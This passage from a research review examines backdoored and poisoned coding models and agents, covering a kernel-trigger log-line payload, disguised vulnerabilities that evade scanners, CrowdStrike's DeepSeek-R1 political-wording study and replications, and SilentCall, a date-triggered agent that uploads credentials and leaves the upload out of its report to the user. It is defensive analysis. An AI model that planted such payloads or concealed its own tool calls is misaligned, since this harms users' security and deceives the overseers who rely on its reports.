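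A reviewer who compares the old and new versions sees four changes: a new variable that holds the setting, the log line, a condition that now uses the variable, and the release in its new place. Because of the bug report, the reviewer will check whether the function still accesses the memory after releasing it. The other three changes are enough to show that it doesn't, so the reviewer has little reason to think about the log line, which looks like leftover debugging code. Tests of the function would also pass, since the line doesn't affect its result.

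Mada concludes that a reviewer who checks whether the bug has been fixed will approve the patch. This is plausible, but he didn't test it on any reviewers. The message in the demonstration was a single word announcing a hack, which most readers would question. The post also states that the line never comes first in a function, but the line does come first in the second of its two examples.

#### Weighing the result

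AISLE sells a security product for organisations that run models on their own computers, and the post ends by promoting it. The company therefore has an interest in making backdoored models look like a serious and common danger. The figures are the company's own, though this interest doesn't make them wrong.

The evidence behind the perfect scores is also narrow. The 463 kernel tasks that were new to the models came from only four files. The post says that the result holds in nine parts of the kernel, but those files cover only four of them, and the evidence for the other five comes from files whose paths the models had seen in training. The functions in the two published examples are short and generic, and appear to have been written for the test. Each task also gave the model a file path, and Mada doesn't separate the effect of the path from that of the coding style. Testing kernel code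 under a neutral path, or other code under a kernel path, would show which the models relied on.

The model produced no stray payloads in 328 tasks, but the actual rate of false triggers could still be as high as about 0.9%. A model that handles thousands of requests a day could therefore insert anywhere from zero to dozens of stray lines daily. A patch counted as correct if it contained the same lines as a reference solution, so the score doesn't show that the patched code ran.

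The largest gap in Mada's experiment is that it doesn't test his claim that a model can learn to insert complex vulnerabilities. His models had to learn one fixed, harmless line that is valid almost anywhere in kernel code. To plant a subtle vulnerability, a model has to write different code each time, suited to the function and hard to tell from an honest mistake. Results from Tran and colleagues suggest that this is harder. Their models had far more training examples than the 2,500 used in most of Mada's runs, but still wrote vulnerable code in only 35% to 95% of suitable cases.

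The demonstration is better evidence about precision and cost. All five models learned to single out one project, despite large differences in size and internal design. Training took between 14 minutes and a few hours on a single graphics processor and cost about $30. Katie Paxton-Fear's ten-example experiment in the same month was similarly cheap and had a more dangerous payload, but a small number of examples doesn't show that a backdoor is reliable or well hidden. Together, the experiments suggest that the need for money and computing power will not stop many attackers. They will probably find it harder to get a developer to install the model and to get the flaw past the developer's checks.

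### What review, scanners and tests catch

Evans told Dark Reading that code review by people and analysis tools together is "the best hope" for catching vulnerabilities from a poisoned assistant. Only some of these checks have measured results:

| Check | Code examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ten developers using the assistant | CodeBreaker's suggestions | None removed the flaws |
| CodeQL | 750 disguised samples from CodeBreaker | Caught 46 (6%) |
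| SonarCloud, a commercial scanner | 650 of the same samples | Caught 5 (under 1%) |
| GPT-4 | 150 tests of more heavily disguised code from CodeBreaker | Caught 21 (14%) |
| CodeShield, a scanner from Meta | Formatting backdoor: input validation, path traversal, cross-site scripting | Caught none |
| CodeShield | Formatting backdoor: command injection | Caught 74% |

#### Developers and reviewers

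The ten developers in the study by Yan and colleagues had nearly six years of programming experience on average, and six had a background in security. They built a small web application with a poisoned assistant, which suggested code with two planted flaws. Nine accepted at least one of the flawed passages unchanged. The tenth, who was generally dissatisfied with AI-written code, made small changes to improve how the code worked but left both flaws in place. The researchers found no significant difference between participants with security experience and those without, but with so few people, only a very large difference would have shown up.

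Ten out of ten is consistent with a true rate of about 70% or higher. The participants also worked alone on an exercise, with nothing at stake if the code was insecure. The study therefore measures what developers do when an assistant offers them code, not what a second person finds in a formal review. Neither Tran and colleagues nor Mada tested human reviewers.

Careful review is also hard to keep up. Neal Swaelens of the security company Protect AI told Dark Reading that developers may scrutinise an assistant's code at first but come to approve it without thinking. For a payload like Mada's, a narrow rule that a patch should contain only what the fix needs, and that somebody should be able to explain every added line, would be easier to sustain than a general instruction to be careful. The log line fails this test. A vulnerability in the fix itself would pass, because the reviewer could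 explain why the line was there and would have to notice that it was wrong.

#### Static analysis

The static analysis scanners that Yan and colleagues used detected all of TrojanPuzzle's insecure suggestions, whose flaws were not disguised. Detection rates for CodeBreaker were low, as expected for an attack designed to evade scanners. Yan and colleagues used three other scanners while developing the disguises and kept only code that all three missed. The results for CodeQL and SonarCloud are a fairer measure because neither was used at that stage. CodeQL caught 38% of the disguised versions of one flaw and none of several others.

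Whether static analysis detects the formatting backdoor's flaws depends on the scanner. Tran and colleagues describe the backdoor as robust against static analysis because CodeShield missed most of the flaws in code from the smaller model. But they used CodeQL to decide which functions counted as vulnerable, so by construction it caught every flaw they counted. A company that ran CodeQL with the same rules on each completed file would have been warned about all of the CWE-20 flaws behind the 90.9% figure. The result is therefore a warning against relying on a single scanner, and it doesn't show that scanners in general can't detect the flaws. An attacker might still combine a formatting trigger with disguised flaws like those in CodeBreaker, but none of these results shows how well that would work.

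A vulnerability scanner is unlikely to flag Mada's log line, because writing to a log is not a vulnerability. Once somebody notices the line, a text search would find every other copy of it. Searching for the trigger would not help, because the trigger is the kernel code.

Another language model can also review code, but false alarms can make this impractical. Yan and colleagues gave GPT-4 harmless snippets that used two common programming operations. It flagged all 20 snippets with the first operation and 13 of 20 with the second. Developers who get that many false alarms will probably start to ignore them. Newer models may do considerably better, since GPT-4 was the strongest reviewer in the 2024 comparison and is now several generations old.

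#### Tests

Ordinary tests would mostly miss these payloads, as they would a secret default password. To catch improper input validation, a test has to supply hostile input, such as an address that contains the company's name but leads elsewhere. Security teams write such tests for known weak points, and automated tools can generate hostile input in bulk. None of the three studies measured how many of its payloads hostile-input tests would catch.

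The tests should also come from a source other than the suspect model. If the same assistant writes both the address check and its tests, the tests may leave out the one kind of address that the check gets wrong.

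## DeepSeek-R1 and political words: less secure code without proof of a backdoor

In the experiments on coding models so far, researchers installed the backdoor themselves and knew the trigger. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the US security company CrowdStrike, instead tests DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 and whose training outsiders can't inspect. CrowdStrike reported that the model wrote vulnerable code more often when its instructions mentioned subjects that the Chinese Communist Party probably considers sensitive. This could be a backdoor, a side effect of political training or partly chance.

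### What CrowdStrike measured

CrowdStrike wrote 50 coding tasks in ten areas of security, such as database access and cryptography. Each task came with a system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a user's request. The basic version told the model that it was a helpful assistant that generates code. Other versions added a client, a place or a political group, none of which mattered to the task. There were 121 wordings in all, and CrowdStrike sent each task five times under each wording:

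50 tasks × 121 wordings × 5 runs = 30,250 answers per model

The team ran the full 671-billion-parameter model outside DeepSeek's app and online service, so filters there can't explain the results.

A second language model graded each answer from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A person graded 85 of the answers by hand to check this judge. The judge correctly identified whether code was vulnerable in 91% of them, which means it made about eight mistakes. Random mistakes would tend to hide a difference between wordings, but the judge could create a false difference if it graded code more harshly for mentioning Tibet, for example. CrowdStrike doesn't say whether the judge could see such words.

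With the basic prompt, 19% of the answers were vulnerable. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system (the computers that run machinery in places such as power plants) "based in Tibet", the rate was 27.2%. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50%:

27.2% − 19.0% = 8.2 percentage points

8.2 ÷ 19.0 ≈ 43%

### Whether chance could explain the difference

Fifty tasks with five runs each give 250 answers per wording, and 27.2% is exactly 68 of 250. If the baseline also rests on 250 answers, a standard test compares the gap with the variation that chance would produce:

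Average rate = (0.190 + 0.272) ÷ 2 = 0.231

Standard error = √(0.231 × 0.769 × (1/250 + 1/250)) ≈ 0.038

z = 0.082 ÷ 0.038 ≈ 2.2, which gives p ≈ 0.03

If the wording had no effect, a gap this large would appear about 3% of the time. Researchers usually accept anything below 5% for a single comparison planned in advance. But CrowdStrike had 120 wordings to compare with the baseline, and even if none had any effect, three or four would probably differ from it by this much. Under the strictest common correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, a wording would need a gap of about 14 points.

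CrowdStrike calls several of the differences statistically significant but names no test, margin of error or correction for multiple comparisons. It may have stronger evidence than the example it published. The list of wordings suggests that 12 of the 121 included "based in Tibet", which would give 3,000 answers if CrowdStrike pooled them. CrowdStrike says that mentions of Falun Gong (a spiritual movement banned in China), Uyghurs or Tibet led to significantly less secure code. This could refer to pooled results, but CrowdStrike gives no pooled figures.

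Each task was run several times, so the answers are not independent. The gap between 19% and 27.2% is only about 20 answers, and four tasks that went from secure in every run to vulnerable in every run would be enough to produce it. That would be much weaker evidence than 250 independent answers. However, both wordings used the same tasks, so differences in difficulty cancel out, and a task-by-task comparison could make the result stronger. Settling this would require the results for each task.

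The baseline prompt in the published comparison also mentions neither Tibet nor an industrial control system, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*, which relays earlier CrowdStrike figures from the Washington Post, gives a rate of 22.8% for an industrial control system with no political wording. If that figure comes from the same data, adding "based in Tibet" raised the rate by 4.4 percentage points. With 250 answers on each side, z is about 1.1 and p is about 0.26 for that increase, so chance could easily explain it.

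### Refusals and the two published examples

The evidence that DeepSeek-R1 treats these subjects differently is much stronger for refusals. CrowdStrike found that the model refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always wrote it. In some of these cases, the model wrote in its visible reasoning that the group was sensitive but that it would focus on the technical request. It then set out a detailed plan, but its final answer was a one-line refusal. There was no outside filter, so this behaviour must come from the weights.

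*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) supports this with a test that didn't involve code. DeepSeek refused 30.9% of requests on topics sensitive in China, compared with 4.9% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and 0.4% for GPT-5.

CrowdStrike also published two examples of bad code. In one, it asked for a PHP program to process PayPal payments for a financial institution in Tibet. The model's code contained passwords and other secret values, handled user data unsafely and wasn't valid PHP. The model nevertheless wrote that the program followed PayPal's best practices. When the request didn't mention a Tibetan institution, the model gave a secure answer.

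The other example was a website for a Uyghur community, with user accounts and an administrator's page. The site worked, but the model never added a check on who was logged in, so anyone could open the administrator's page. CrowdStrike repeated the request several times and found severe flaws every time. It described the flaws in a similar website for a football fan club as "by no means as severe". CrowdStrike doesn't report how many times it repeated the request or how many flaws the football version had. The Uyghur prompt also combined several of the wordings that CrowdStrike had already identified, so it's impossible to tell from this example which of them mattered.

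### CrowdStrike's explanation

CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine the cause, but it thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained its models specifically to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", so DeepSeek has a reason to give its models political training unrelated to programming. CrowdStrike suggests that the insecure code is an unintended side effect of this training, a case of emergent misalignment.

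Emergent misalignment means that narrow training causes bad behaviour well outside the subject of the training. Researchers introduced the term in 2025 after fine-tuning models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then gave hostile or harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. In CrowdStrike's account, the effect is reversed, and political training leads to careless code. The training teaches the model to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with bad qualities, according to this account, so the words trigger generally bad behaviour, including in coding tasks.

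This is plausible, but CrowdStrike didn't test it. One of the earlier figures fits it. According to Tom's Hardware, the rate of flawed code was highest, at 42.1%, when the client was the Islamic State, a group that nearly any model learns to treat as bad. But the model refused 61% of those requests, so the rate may be based on fewer than 100 answers.

Tom's Hardware lists other explanations, including deliberate sabotage. Another is that the model learned from more and better material about American software projects than about Tibetan ones. The most secure code in CrowdStrike's tests was for American clients, which also fits this explanation. This explanation doesn't require any political training, and a test with places that are obscure but not controversial would help check it.

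### A replication that found no difference

Kroiz and Singh, in *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, tried to reproduce the result in four ways. They first gave the model 20 tasks, five times each, using two of CrowdStrike's political wordings and a control wording. A language model graded the answers from 1 to 5, as in the original study, and the scores were similar for all three wordings.

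This test used only 100 answers per wording, so it is weak evidence. If the true rates were 19% and 27.2%, a test of that size would detect the difference only about 28% of the time. The grader also judged 85% of the control answers vulnerable, which left little room for an increase. One reader who looked through those answers agreed that they were insecure. The tasks or the grading standard therefore probably differed a great deal from CrowdStrike's.

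In the second attempt, Kroiz and Singh asked the grader a yes-or-no question about a specific flaw in each task, and again found no noticeable difference. In the third, they checked whether political wording made the model worse at programming in general. The model solved the problems normally even for a fictional company that promoted Falun Gong, and began to refuse only when they added that the company had links to a "terrorist group". If political words caused bad behaviour of every kind, they would probably have made the model worse at these problems too.

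Their fourth attempt is the most informative because it used 282 prompts from CyberSecEval 4, a collection that Meta and CrowdStrike built, and replaced the language-model grader with static analysis. It also found no noticeable difference. With 282 answers per wording and a baseline near 19%, it would have had about a 64% chance of detecting an 8.2-point increase, so all four attempts could have missed a real effect of that size. Kroiz and Singh say that CrowdStrike left out many details of its design and that they have no background in security, so they present the result as a warning to others who might try the same thing.

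### Booz Allen's test of US government users

The consultancy and defence contractor Booz Allen Hamilton tested whether models write worse code for the US government. Its *What's in America's Code?* (2026) compares four Chinese models with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The main chart shows how a vulnerability score changes when the prompt says the code is for a US federal agency. A separate test measured how often each model refused to write software for US agencies on subjects sensitive in China, such as a reporting service for Chinese whistleblowers.

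| Model | Change in vulnerability score | Refusals on sensitive subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | +130% | 54% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +20% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +5% | 8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −18% | 2% |

Booz Allen's press release says that three of the four Chinese models produced "significantly more vulnerable code", but the report and its technical appendix give no statistical tests or margins of error. The 5% increase for DeepSeek could easily be noise. The 130% increase for Qwen3-Coder is harder to dismiss, but also hard to assess. According to the appendix, only 1,016 of 3,389 runs received a vulnerability score, because of refusals, and the team repeated key tests up to 15 times. The example beside the chart is a single task, an internal administration page. If the chart covers only that task, each figure compares at most about 15 answers with 15 others.

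Refusals could also distort the comparison, because if a model refuses more often for one client than for another, the scored answers may come from different tasks. Some of the longer user descriptions also differ in more than the client. The one for an American defence contractor includes a requirement that the code meet strict security standards, while the neutral one doesn't mention security, so a difference in results could come from either the client or the requirement. The main chart appears to use a shorter wording that avoids this problem.

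In the table, models that refused sensitive tasks more often didn't consistently show a larger increase in insecure code. Kimi K2.5 refused about a third of these tasks, but its code was no less secure when written for a federal agency. MiniMax refused most often, yet its increase was far smaller than Qwen3-Coder's. Five models are too few to rule out a connection, but if political training caused both the refusals and the insecure code, the two would probably be more closely correlated.

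Booz Allen says it has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws intentionally and that it saw no model insert a backdoor. Its closest evidence of a decision by a model is a reasoning trace in which MiniMax quoted a rule against helping with military systems before writing the code anyway. The code referred to six software packages that apparently don't exist, and a scanner found more problems in it than in any other MiniMax answer of that kind. The published part of the trace shows a conflict over whether to help but doesn't mention planting flaws.

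The report's appendix says that every Chinese developer's model refused the China-related version of each task in all cases, but its chart gives refusal rates from 8% to 80%. The report also says that the team used both online services and local copies, while a company representative told Fox News (*Chinese AI models raise sleeper agent fears*) that the company reached the Chinese models online. The method of access matters because an online service can add instructions or filters that aren't in the weights.

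Booz Allen also has a commercial interest in the subject. It promotes its own ability to test models, and it recommends that the government ban Chinese models from official and critical systems. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* notes that the company sells AI evaluation services. The article also notes that Kimi K2.5 had a better overall security score than Claude.

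Two researchers interviewed by Fox News disagreed about the report. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London said that real officials would be unlikely to write such prompts and that the published evidence didn't support claims about Chinese models in general. The independent researcher Lennart Heim found the study credible but thought the difference was probably not large in practice. He considered it "pretty implausible" that Chinese developers had planted these triggers deliberately. Heim also said that such prompts could arise without anyone writing them, because an agent reads a project's files by itself and a licence notice at the top of a file often names the company or agency that owns the code.

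### Ordinary effects of wording

Changing a prompt's wording can change the code even when the prompt isn't political. *CIPHER* (2026) compared neutral prompts with ones that encouraged secure or insecure code, across seven models. The share of answers with at least one flaw was 76.9% with insecure wording, 74.2% with neutral wording and 71.7% with secure wording. An 8.2-point effect from mentioning a control system in Tibet would be large by comparison, which is a reason to replicate it carefully. In the same test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worst of the seven models and the Chinese model Qwen2.5 Coder 7B did best, so models from one country aren't better or worse on every measure.

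*SECDRIFT* (Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran, 2026) tested whether naming an industry in a prompt affects the security of generated code. Seven models received nine coding tasks, each covering a different type of flaw, in neutral versions and in versions for eight sectors, including defence, government, energy and nuclear power. Static analysis flagged 14.0% of programs from neutral prompts and 11.4% from industry prompts, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.24). In a cleaner comparison that changed only the terminology and not the task, the rates were 14.0% and 13.2% (p = 0.76).

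None of the eight sectors differed significantly from the baseline. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 9 points or more in a single sector, so it could have missed a difference as large as CrowdStrike's. Its prompts also named no countries or political groups. It provides almost no evidence about DeepSeek-R1 in particular, because the model returned code for only 43% of prompts and gave 10 usable answers at baseline.

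The SecDrift results show how a few tasks can dominate an average. Two of the nine tasks accounted for the whole 2.7-point gap, and without them the gap slightly reversed. An analysis that compared answers within each task found fewer flaws with the industry prompts, but that difference came from the same two tasks, and the industry prompts had also changed what those tasks required. CrowdStrike could check its own result by removing one task at a time.

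The scanners missed some flaws too. Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran manually examined 90 programs from the six tasks in which the scanners had found nothing, and 24 were vulnerable. These included 14 of the 15 programs that should have prevented cross-site scripting. Kroiz and Singh's fourth attempt also relied on static analysis, so it could have overlooked an effect limited to flaws that such tools miss.

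The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST, has also evaluated DeepSeek's models, as reported in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The centre compared DeepSeek-R1 and two later DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*. Its main findings were that the DeepSeek models lagged in performance and security and censored political subjects. This supports the claim that the models had political training, but doesn't show whether political words make their code less secure.

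### What behaviour can show about intent

FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, wrote that CrowdStrike's findings highlight a growing threat of "adversarial influence and cyber espionage". This claim goes well beyond what CrowdStrike concluded. Testing a model's outputs can show that a behaviour depends on a condition, but not that somebody deliberately created that dependence. Many conditions affect a model by accident, and searches for triggers also find odd phrases in models that nobody poisoned.

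The small effect of political words on DeepSeek-R1's code makes a backdoor less likely but doesn't rule it out. The formatting backdoor that Tran and colleagues built put one type of flaw into about nine in ten suitable functions. If CrowdStrike's figures are right, the Tibet wording introduced flaws into about one in ten answers that would otherwise have been secure (8.2 ÷ 81). A backdoor with such a small effect would be unreliable, and the 45% refusal rate for Falun Gong would draw attention to it. However, an attacker might prefer a low rate because the flaws would look like ordinary mistakes.

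Before anyone argues about intent, somebody needs to establish the effect. A planned comparison between 19% and 27.2% needs about 410 answers per wording for an 80% chance of success, or about 1,000 with a correction for 120 comparisons. Isolating the 4.4 points that "based in Tibet" may add to an industrial control system would take about 1,500. These numbers assume independent answers, so new tasks would be worth more than further runs of the old ones. If the effect held up, several kinds of evidence would help to separate a backdoor from a bias:

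| Evidence | More likely with a backdoor | More likely with a bias |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | A narrow condition works, and similar wordings don't | Many disliked or unfamiliar names have some effect |
| Flaws | The same exploitable flaw, in code that otherwise works | Assorted mistakes, including code that doesn't run |
| Inside the model | A mechanism that affects code but not political answers | Weakening the political behaviour also improves the code |
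| Training data | Examples that pair the wording with vulnerable code | Political examples that contain no code |

The available evidence on the wording of prompts and the flaws in the code favours a bias over a backdoor. CrowdStrike reports effects for several groups and places, and its PayPal example included invalid code. But neither finding is conclusive, since an attacker could train a model to respond to a list of names or to make varied mistakes.

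Researchers can look for the internal evidence because the weights are public. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identifies a pattern of activity in a DeepSeek-R1 model that is linked to agreement with the Chinese government. Its evaluation varied the strength of the pattern and graded the model's answers to 30 political questions at each strength. Repeating this with CrowdStrike's coding tasks would directly test CrowdStrike's explanation. Political training would be the likely cause if weakening the pattern made the Tibetan client's code as secure as everyone else's, but that explanation would lose much of its support if the code stayed just as bad.

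Training records would be the best evidence of intent, and DeepSeek holds them. Even if they included examples that pair "Tibet" with vulnerable code, that wouldn't prove the company meant to plant a backdoor, because an outsider could have put the examples on the public web for DeepSeek to collect. Investigators would also need to know who added the examples and why.

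## SilentCall: an agent that makes a hidden tool call after a set date

A harmful tool call, unlike insecure code, can do damage during a task that otherwise goes well. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) built an agent that makes such a call and then leaves it out of its report to the user.

### Agent backdoors in 2024

*BadAgent* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2024) put backdoors into three open-weight models with 6 to 13 billion parameters, which worked as agents on a command line, on websites and in an online shop. Some triggers were in the user's message, and others were in the agent's surroundings, such as an invisible button on a web page that the backdoored agent would click. The payload appeared in 85% to 100% of triggered tests and in none of the untriggered ones. The attack took at most 500 poisoned examples, but they made up half of the fine-tuning data in the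 main experiments, which *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out is not a tiny share.

When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the agents again on clean data, the attack still succeeded at least 90% of the time. In later experiments by Zhan and colleagues, similar training reduced the success rate to 20% or less. The amount of clean training may explain part of the difference, since Wang and colleagues had only 30% of a small dataset left for it.

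The command-line agent didn't hide its payload very well. It got 37% to 69% of the user's own steps right when the trigger was present, compared with 61% to 72% when the trigger was absent, so a user might have noticed that the task had gone wrong.

Yang, Bi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents* that a backdoored agent can still give a correct final answer. They trained an agent to prefer one translation tool. The translations were as good as before, but whoever ran that tool could have read every text. They also trained a shopping agent to choose one brand whenever a user wanted sneakers. With 50 poisoned examples, this worked in 100% of tests when the trigger was in the user's request and in 78% when it was in the shop's search results. A defence designed for text classifiers missed more than 80% of the backdoored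 cases when set to wrongly flag 5% of clean ones.

### One request with and without the trigger

SilentCall combines a harmful command, as in BadAgent, with a correct final answer. Pallakonda and colleagues fine-tuned two open-weight Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on conversations about software engineering. The trigger is a date in 2026 in the system prompt, where agent software often puts the current date. The payload is a command that uploads the computer's environment variables, settings that often include passwords and access keys, to online storage. The storage address in the experiment didn't exist, so no data leaked.

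Suppose a user asks the agent why a web server keeps restarting:

| Stage | Date in 2025 | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Find out why the server restarts | The same |
| Tool calls | Read the server's log | Read the server's log, and upload the credentials |
| Results that the software returns | The log | The log, and a confirmation of the upload |
| Reply to the user | The server is running out of memory | The same |

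In the second case, the software runs both calls and returns both results to the model. The model therefore has the confirmation in its context when it writes the reply, but the reply covers only the log.

A user who looked at the list of tool calls could still see the upload, but many people stop looking after a while or let the software approve calls automatically. Anthropic found that its users approved about 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention to each prompt as they saw more of them. Most calls are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, but it does mean that a bad call appears among many good ones.

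### Results for the two models

Pallakonda and colleagues tested each model on 1,000 requests it hadn't seen in training, once with a date in 2026 and once with an earlier date. For comparison, they fine-tuned a clean version of each model on the same conversations without the poisoned copies.

| Model | Correct tool call, trigger absent | Attack success rate | False trigger rate | Replies that mention the upload |
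|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, original | 57.3% | 0% | 0% | – |
| 4 billion, clean fine-tuning | 87.7% | 0% | 0% | – |
| 4 billion, poisoned | 88.0% | 99.6% | 0.3% | 0% |
| 8 billion, original | 60.4% | 0% | 0% | – |
| 8 billion, clean fine-tuning | 87.5% | 0% | 0% | – |
| 8 billion, poisoned | 89.3% | 99.7% | 0.6% | 0% |

The clean versions never made the malicious call, so the backdoor came from the poisoned examples. The poisoned models were also much better at the job than the originals, which gives users a good reason to adopt them. Versions given further reinforcement learning had attack success rates of 99.7% to 99.9% and false trigger rates of at most 0.3%, so the extra training had little effect on the backdoor.

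In 95% to 97% of successful attacks, the agent made the malicious call alongside the call the user needed. In the rest, it made only the malicious call, which is easier to notice because the agent hasn't done what the user asked.

The 0% in the last column depends on how the researchers counted. They searched the replies for a distinctive part of the command and checked the matches by hand. This search would have missed a vague remark that the agent had also saved some settings, so the true rate could be a little higher. The 0% also comes from tests in which the model always picked its most likely next token. With more random output, the rate stayed below 0.4%.

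The poisoned models scored about the same as the cleanly fine-tuned ones when averaged over 18 standard benchmarks. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 55.5% before fine-tuning, 56.0% after clean fine-tuning and 55.4% to 56.1% in its poisoned versions. The smaller model fell from 52.1% to about 46% when poisoned, but clean fine-tuning lowered it further, to 44.9%. Someone who compared the smaller poisoned model with the original could therefore reasonably blame the drop on ordinary fine-tuning.

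Scores on individual benchmarks varied more than the averages. The smaller poisoned model scored 30.0% on one coding benchmark, compared with 11.1% for the clean model of the same size. On a test of everyday reasoning, the poisoned model scored 56.6% and the clean one 67.3%. Pallakonda and colleagues trained only one clean model of each size, so they can't tell how much of this is normal variation between training runs. Their claim that the attack leaves no trace on standard benchmarks is therefore better supported for the averages than for individual scores.

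All of this evidence comes from two fairly small models in one family, with one trigger and one payload. According to the abstract, the attack begins once the date reaches a chosen year. But 2026 was the only triggering year in the reported tests, so it isn't clear that the uploads would continue in 2027. The tests also didn't cover a victim who fine-tunes the model again.

The backdoor works only if software gives the model the date. A tester can easily check for a date trigger by changing the date in the system prompt. But Pallakonda and colleagues note that a region, an account or a topic could work equally well as a trigger, and nobody can test every condition that might appear in a model's input.

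### How the model learns to stay silent

Each conversation was in the training data twice. The poisoned copy had a date in 2026, one extra tool call and a made-up result for that call. Everything else was the same, including the final reply, which didn't mention an upload because it came from a conversation without one.

These examples taught the models to make the upload in 2026 and then reply only about the requested work. No example contained an instruction to hide anything. When the researchers showed the original model the same call and its result, it mentioned the upload in more than 90% of its replies, so the fine-tuning caused the models to leave it out. The later reinforcement learning gave a higher reward for replies that omitted the upload, but the models were already omitting it, with no room for improvement.

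Some of the models in Anthropic's 2024 experiment learned to write reasoning about deceiving their developers. SilentCall's training didn't require such reasoning, so a defender can't count on finding a written plan to conceal the call. The Qwen3 models write reasoning before they answer, but the disclosure rates were measured only on the response. Pallakonda and colleagues recommend that future tests include the reasoning too.

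### Why the number of poisoned examples mattered

Pallakonda and colleagues trained the smaller model 161 times with different amounts of poisoned and clean data. They counted the backdoor as installed if the attack success rate reached 90%. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached that rate, even when nearly half of the training data was poisoned. Success became common at about 1,000 poisoned examples.

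They say that the poisoned share, by contrast, shows no steady trend. Their own figures do show one:

| Poisoned share of the data | Runs that installed the backdoor |
|---|---|
| Under 15% | 0 of 18 |
| 15–25% | 2 of 29 |
| 25–35% | 22 of 48 |
| 35–45% | 6 of 17 |
| 45–55% | 12 of 25 |
| 55–65% | 17 of 20 |
| Over 65% | 4 of 4 |

The one dip, at 35–45%, could easily be due to chance. However, runs with a larger share usually had more poisoned examples too, so the table can't show which of the two mattered. Every run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples failed, whatever the share, which is better evidence that the number matters more. This agrees with what Souly and colleagues found for simpler payloads.

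A likely reason is that the clean examples didn't contradict the poisoned ones. Every clean example had an earlier date, so none showed the model what to do in 2026. Adding more of them didn't change the number of poisoned examples that taught the model to make the upload.

The clean examples did affect how well the backdoor stayed hidden. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, 20 of the 27 models with an installed backdoor also made the malicious call on more than 2% of untriggered requests, compared with only 5 of 36 when they didn't. Ordinary testing would probably expose many of those 20 models.

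Chance also affected how well the attack worked. Four training runs used the same amounts of data and differed only in the random numbers used during training, yet their attack success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%. Their training loss, the usual measure of how well a model has learned its examples, was almost identical. A company that unknowingly trained on poisoned data therefore couldn't tell from its training records whether the model had learned the backdoor.

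A threshold of 1,000 examples is no obstacle for a publisher who controls all of the training data. The result matters more to a company that fine-tunes its own agent on a dataset that outsiders contribute to.

### Four ways to look for the backdoor

Pallakonda and colleagues tested four detection methods, which differ mostly in what the defender needs:

| Method | What the defender needs | Result |
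|---|---|---|
| Alignment benchmarks | The suspect model and a matched clean model | Failed |
| Comparing weights | The suspect's weights, the original weights and a matched clean model | Poisoned models had changed about 1.5 to 2.2 times as much as clean ones |
| Sampling at high temperature | The suspect's weights and a way to recognise the payload | Payload on about 2% to 4% of untriggered prompts, and never from the clean model |
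| Runtime monitor | The agent's tool calls and conversations | Caught every payload, with false alarms on 1.73% of harmless calls |

#### Alignment benchmarks

Four honesty and safety benchmarks, covering truthfulness, social bias and unnecessary refusals, did not reveal the poisoning. On the truthfulness test, the larger poisoned model scored 55.6% and its clean counterpart scored 55.3%. Both scored far below the original model's 67.0%, so fine-tuning caused the drop with or without poisoned data. The poisoned models did slightly better than the clean ones on the test of unnecessary refusals.

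The largest gap was on a test of social bias, where the larger poisoned model scored 84.6% and the clean one 92.3%. The gap appeared in only one model size, and with a single clean model to compare against, it could be ordinary variation. As with the other benchmarks, none of the questions contained the trigger.

#### Comparing weights with a matched clean model

Any fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so a difference from the original doesn't show that the model was poisoned. Pallakonda and colleagues therefore tested whether the poisoned model had changed more than a clean model they had trained the same way. For each block of weights, they measured how much the distribution of values differed from the original, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

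In the smaller models, the largest change was 0.0067 for the poisoned version and 0.0030 for the clean one, a ratio of 2.2. In the larger models it was 0.0410 and 0.0280, a ratio of 1.46. Part of this gap arose because the poisoned models were trained on twice as much data and for longer. After the same number of training steps, the ratio was 1.95 for the smaller models and 1.25 for the larger ones. The larger models' ratio is below the 1.3 cut-off that the researchers suggest for flagging a model.

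This method is hard to use on a stranger's model. The clean model in the experiment learned from the same conversations as the poisoned model, minus the poisoned copies, but a site such as Hugging Face wouldn't normally have a publisher's training data. The publisher could also misstate how it trained the model. Pallakonda and colleagues didn't test how closely the two training processes have to match. They also didn't compare the poisoned model with one that had learned a harmless extra habit, which might change the weights just as much.

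#### Sampling at high temperature

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. The temperature setting controls how closely the model's choices follow these probabilities. At temperature 0, the model always chooses the most likely token. At temperature 1, it chooses in proportion to the probabilities, and higher temperatures make it choose unlikely tokens more often.

Suppose that a backdoored model has made the call the user needs and can either stop or start another one. Without the trigger, it gives the second option a probability of 0.1%. Temperature 2 replaces each probability by its square root and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

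√0.001 ÷ (√0.001 + √0.999) ≈ 0.031

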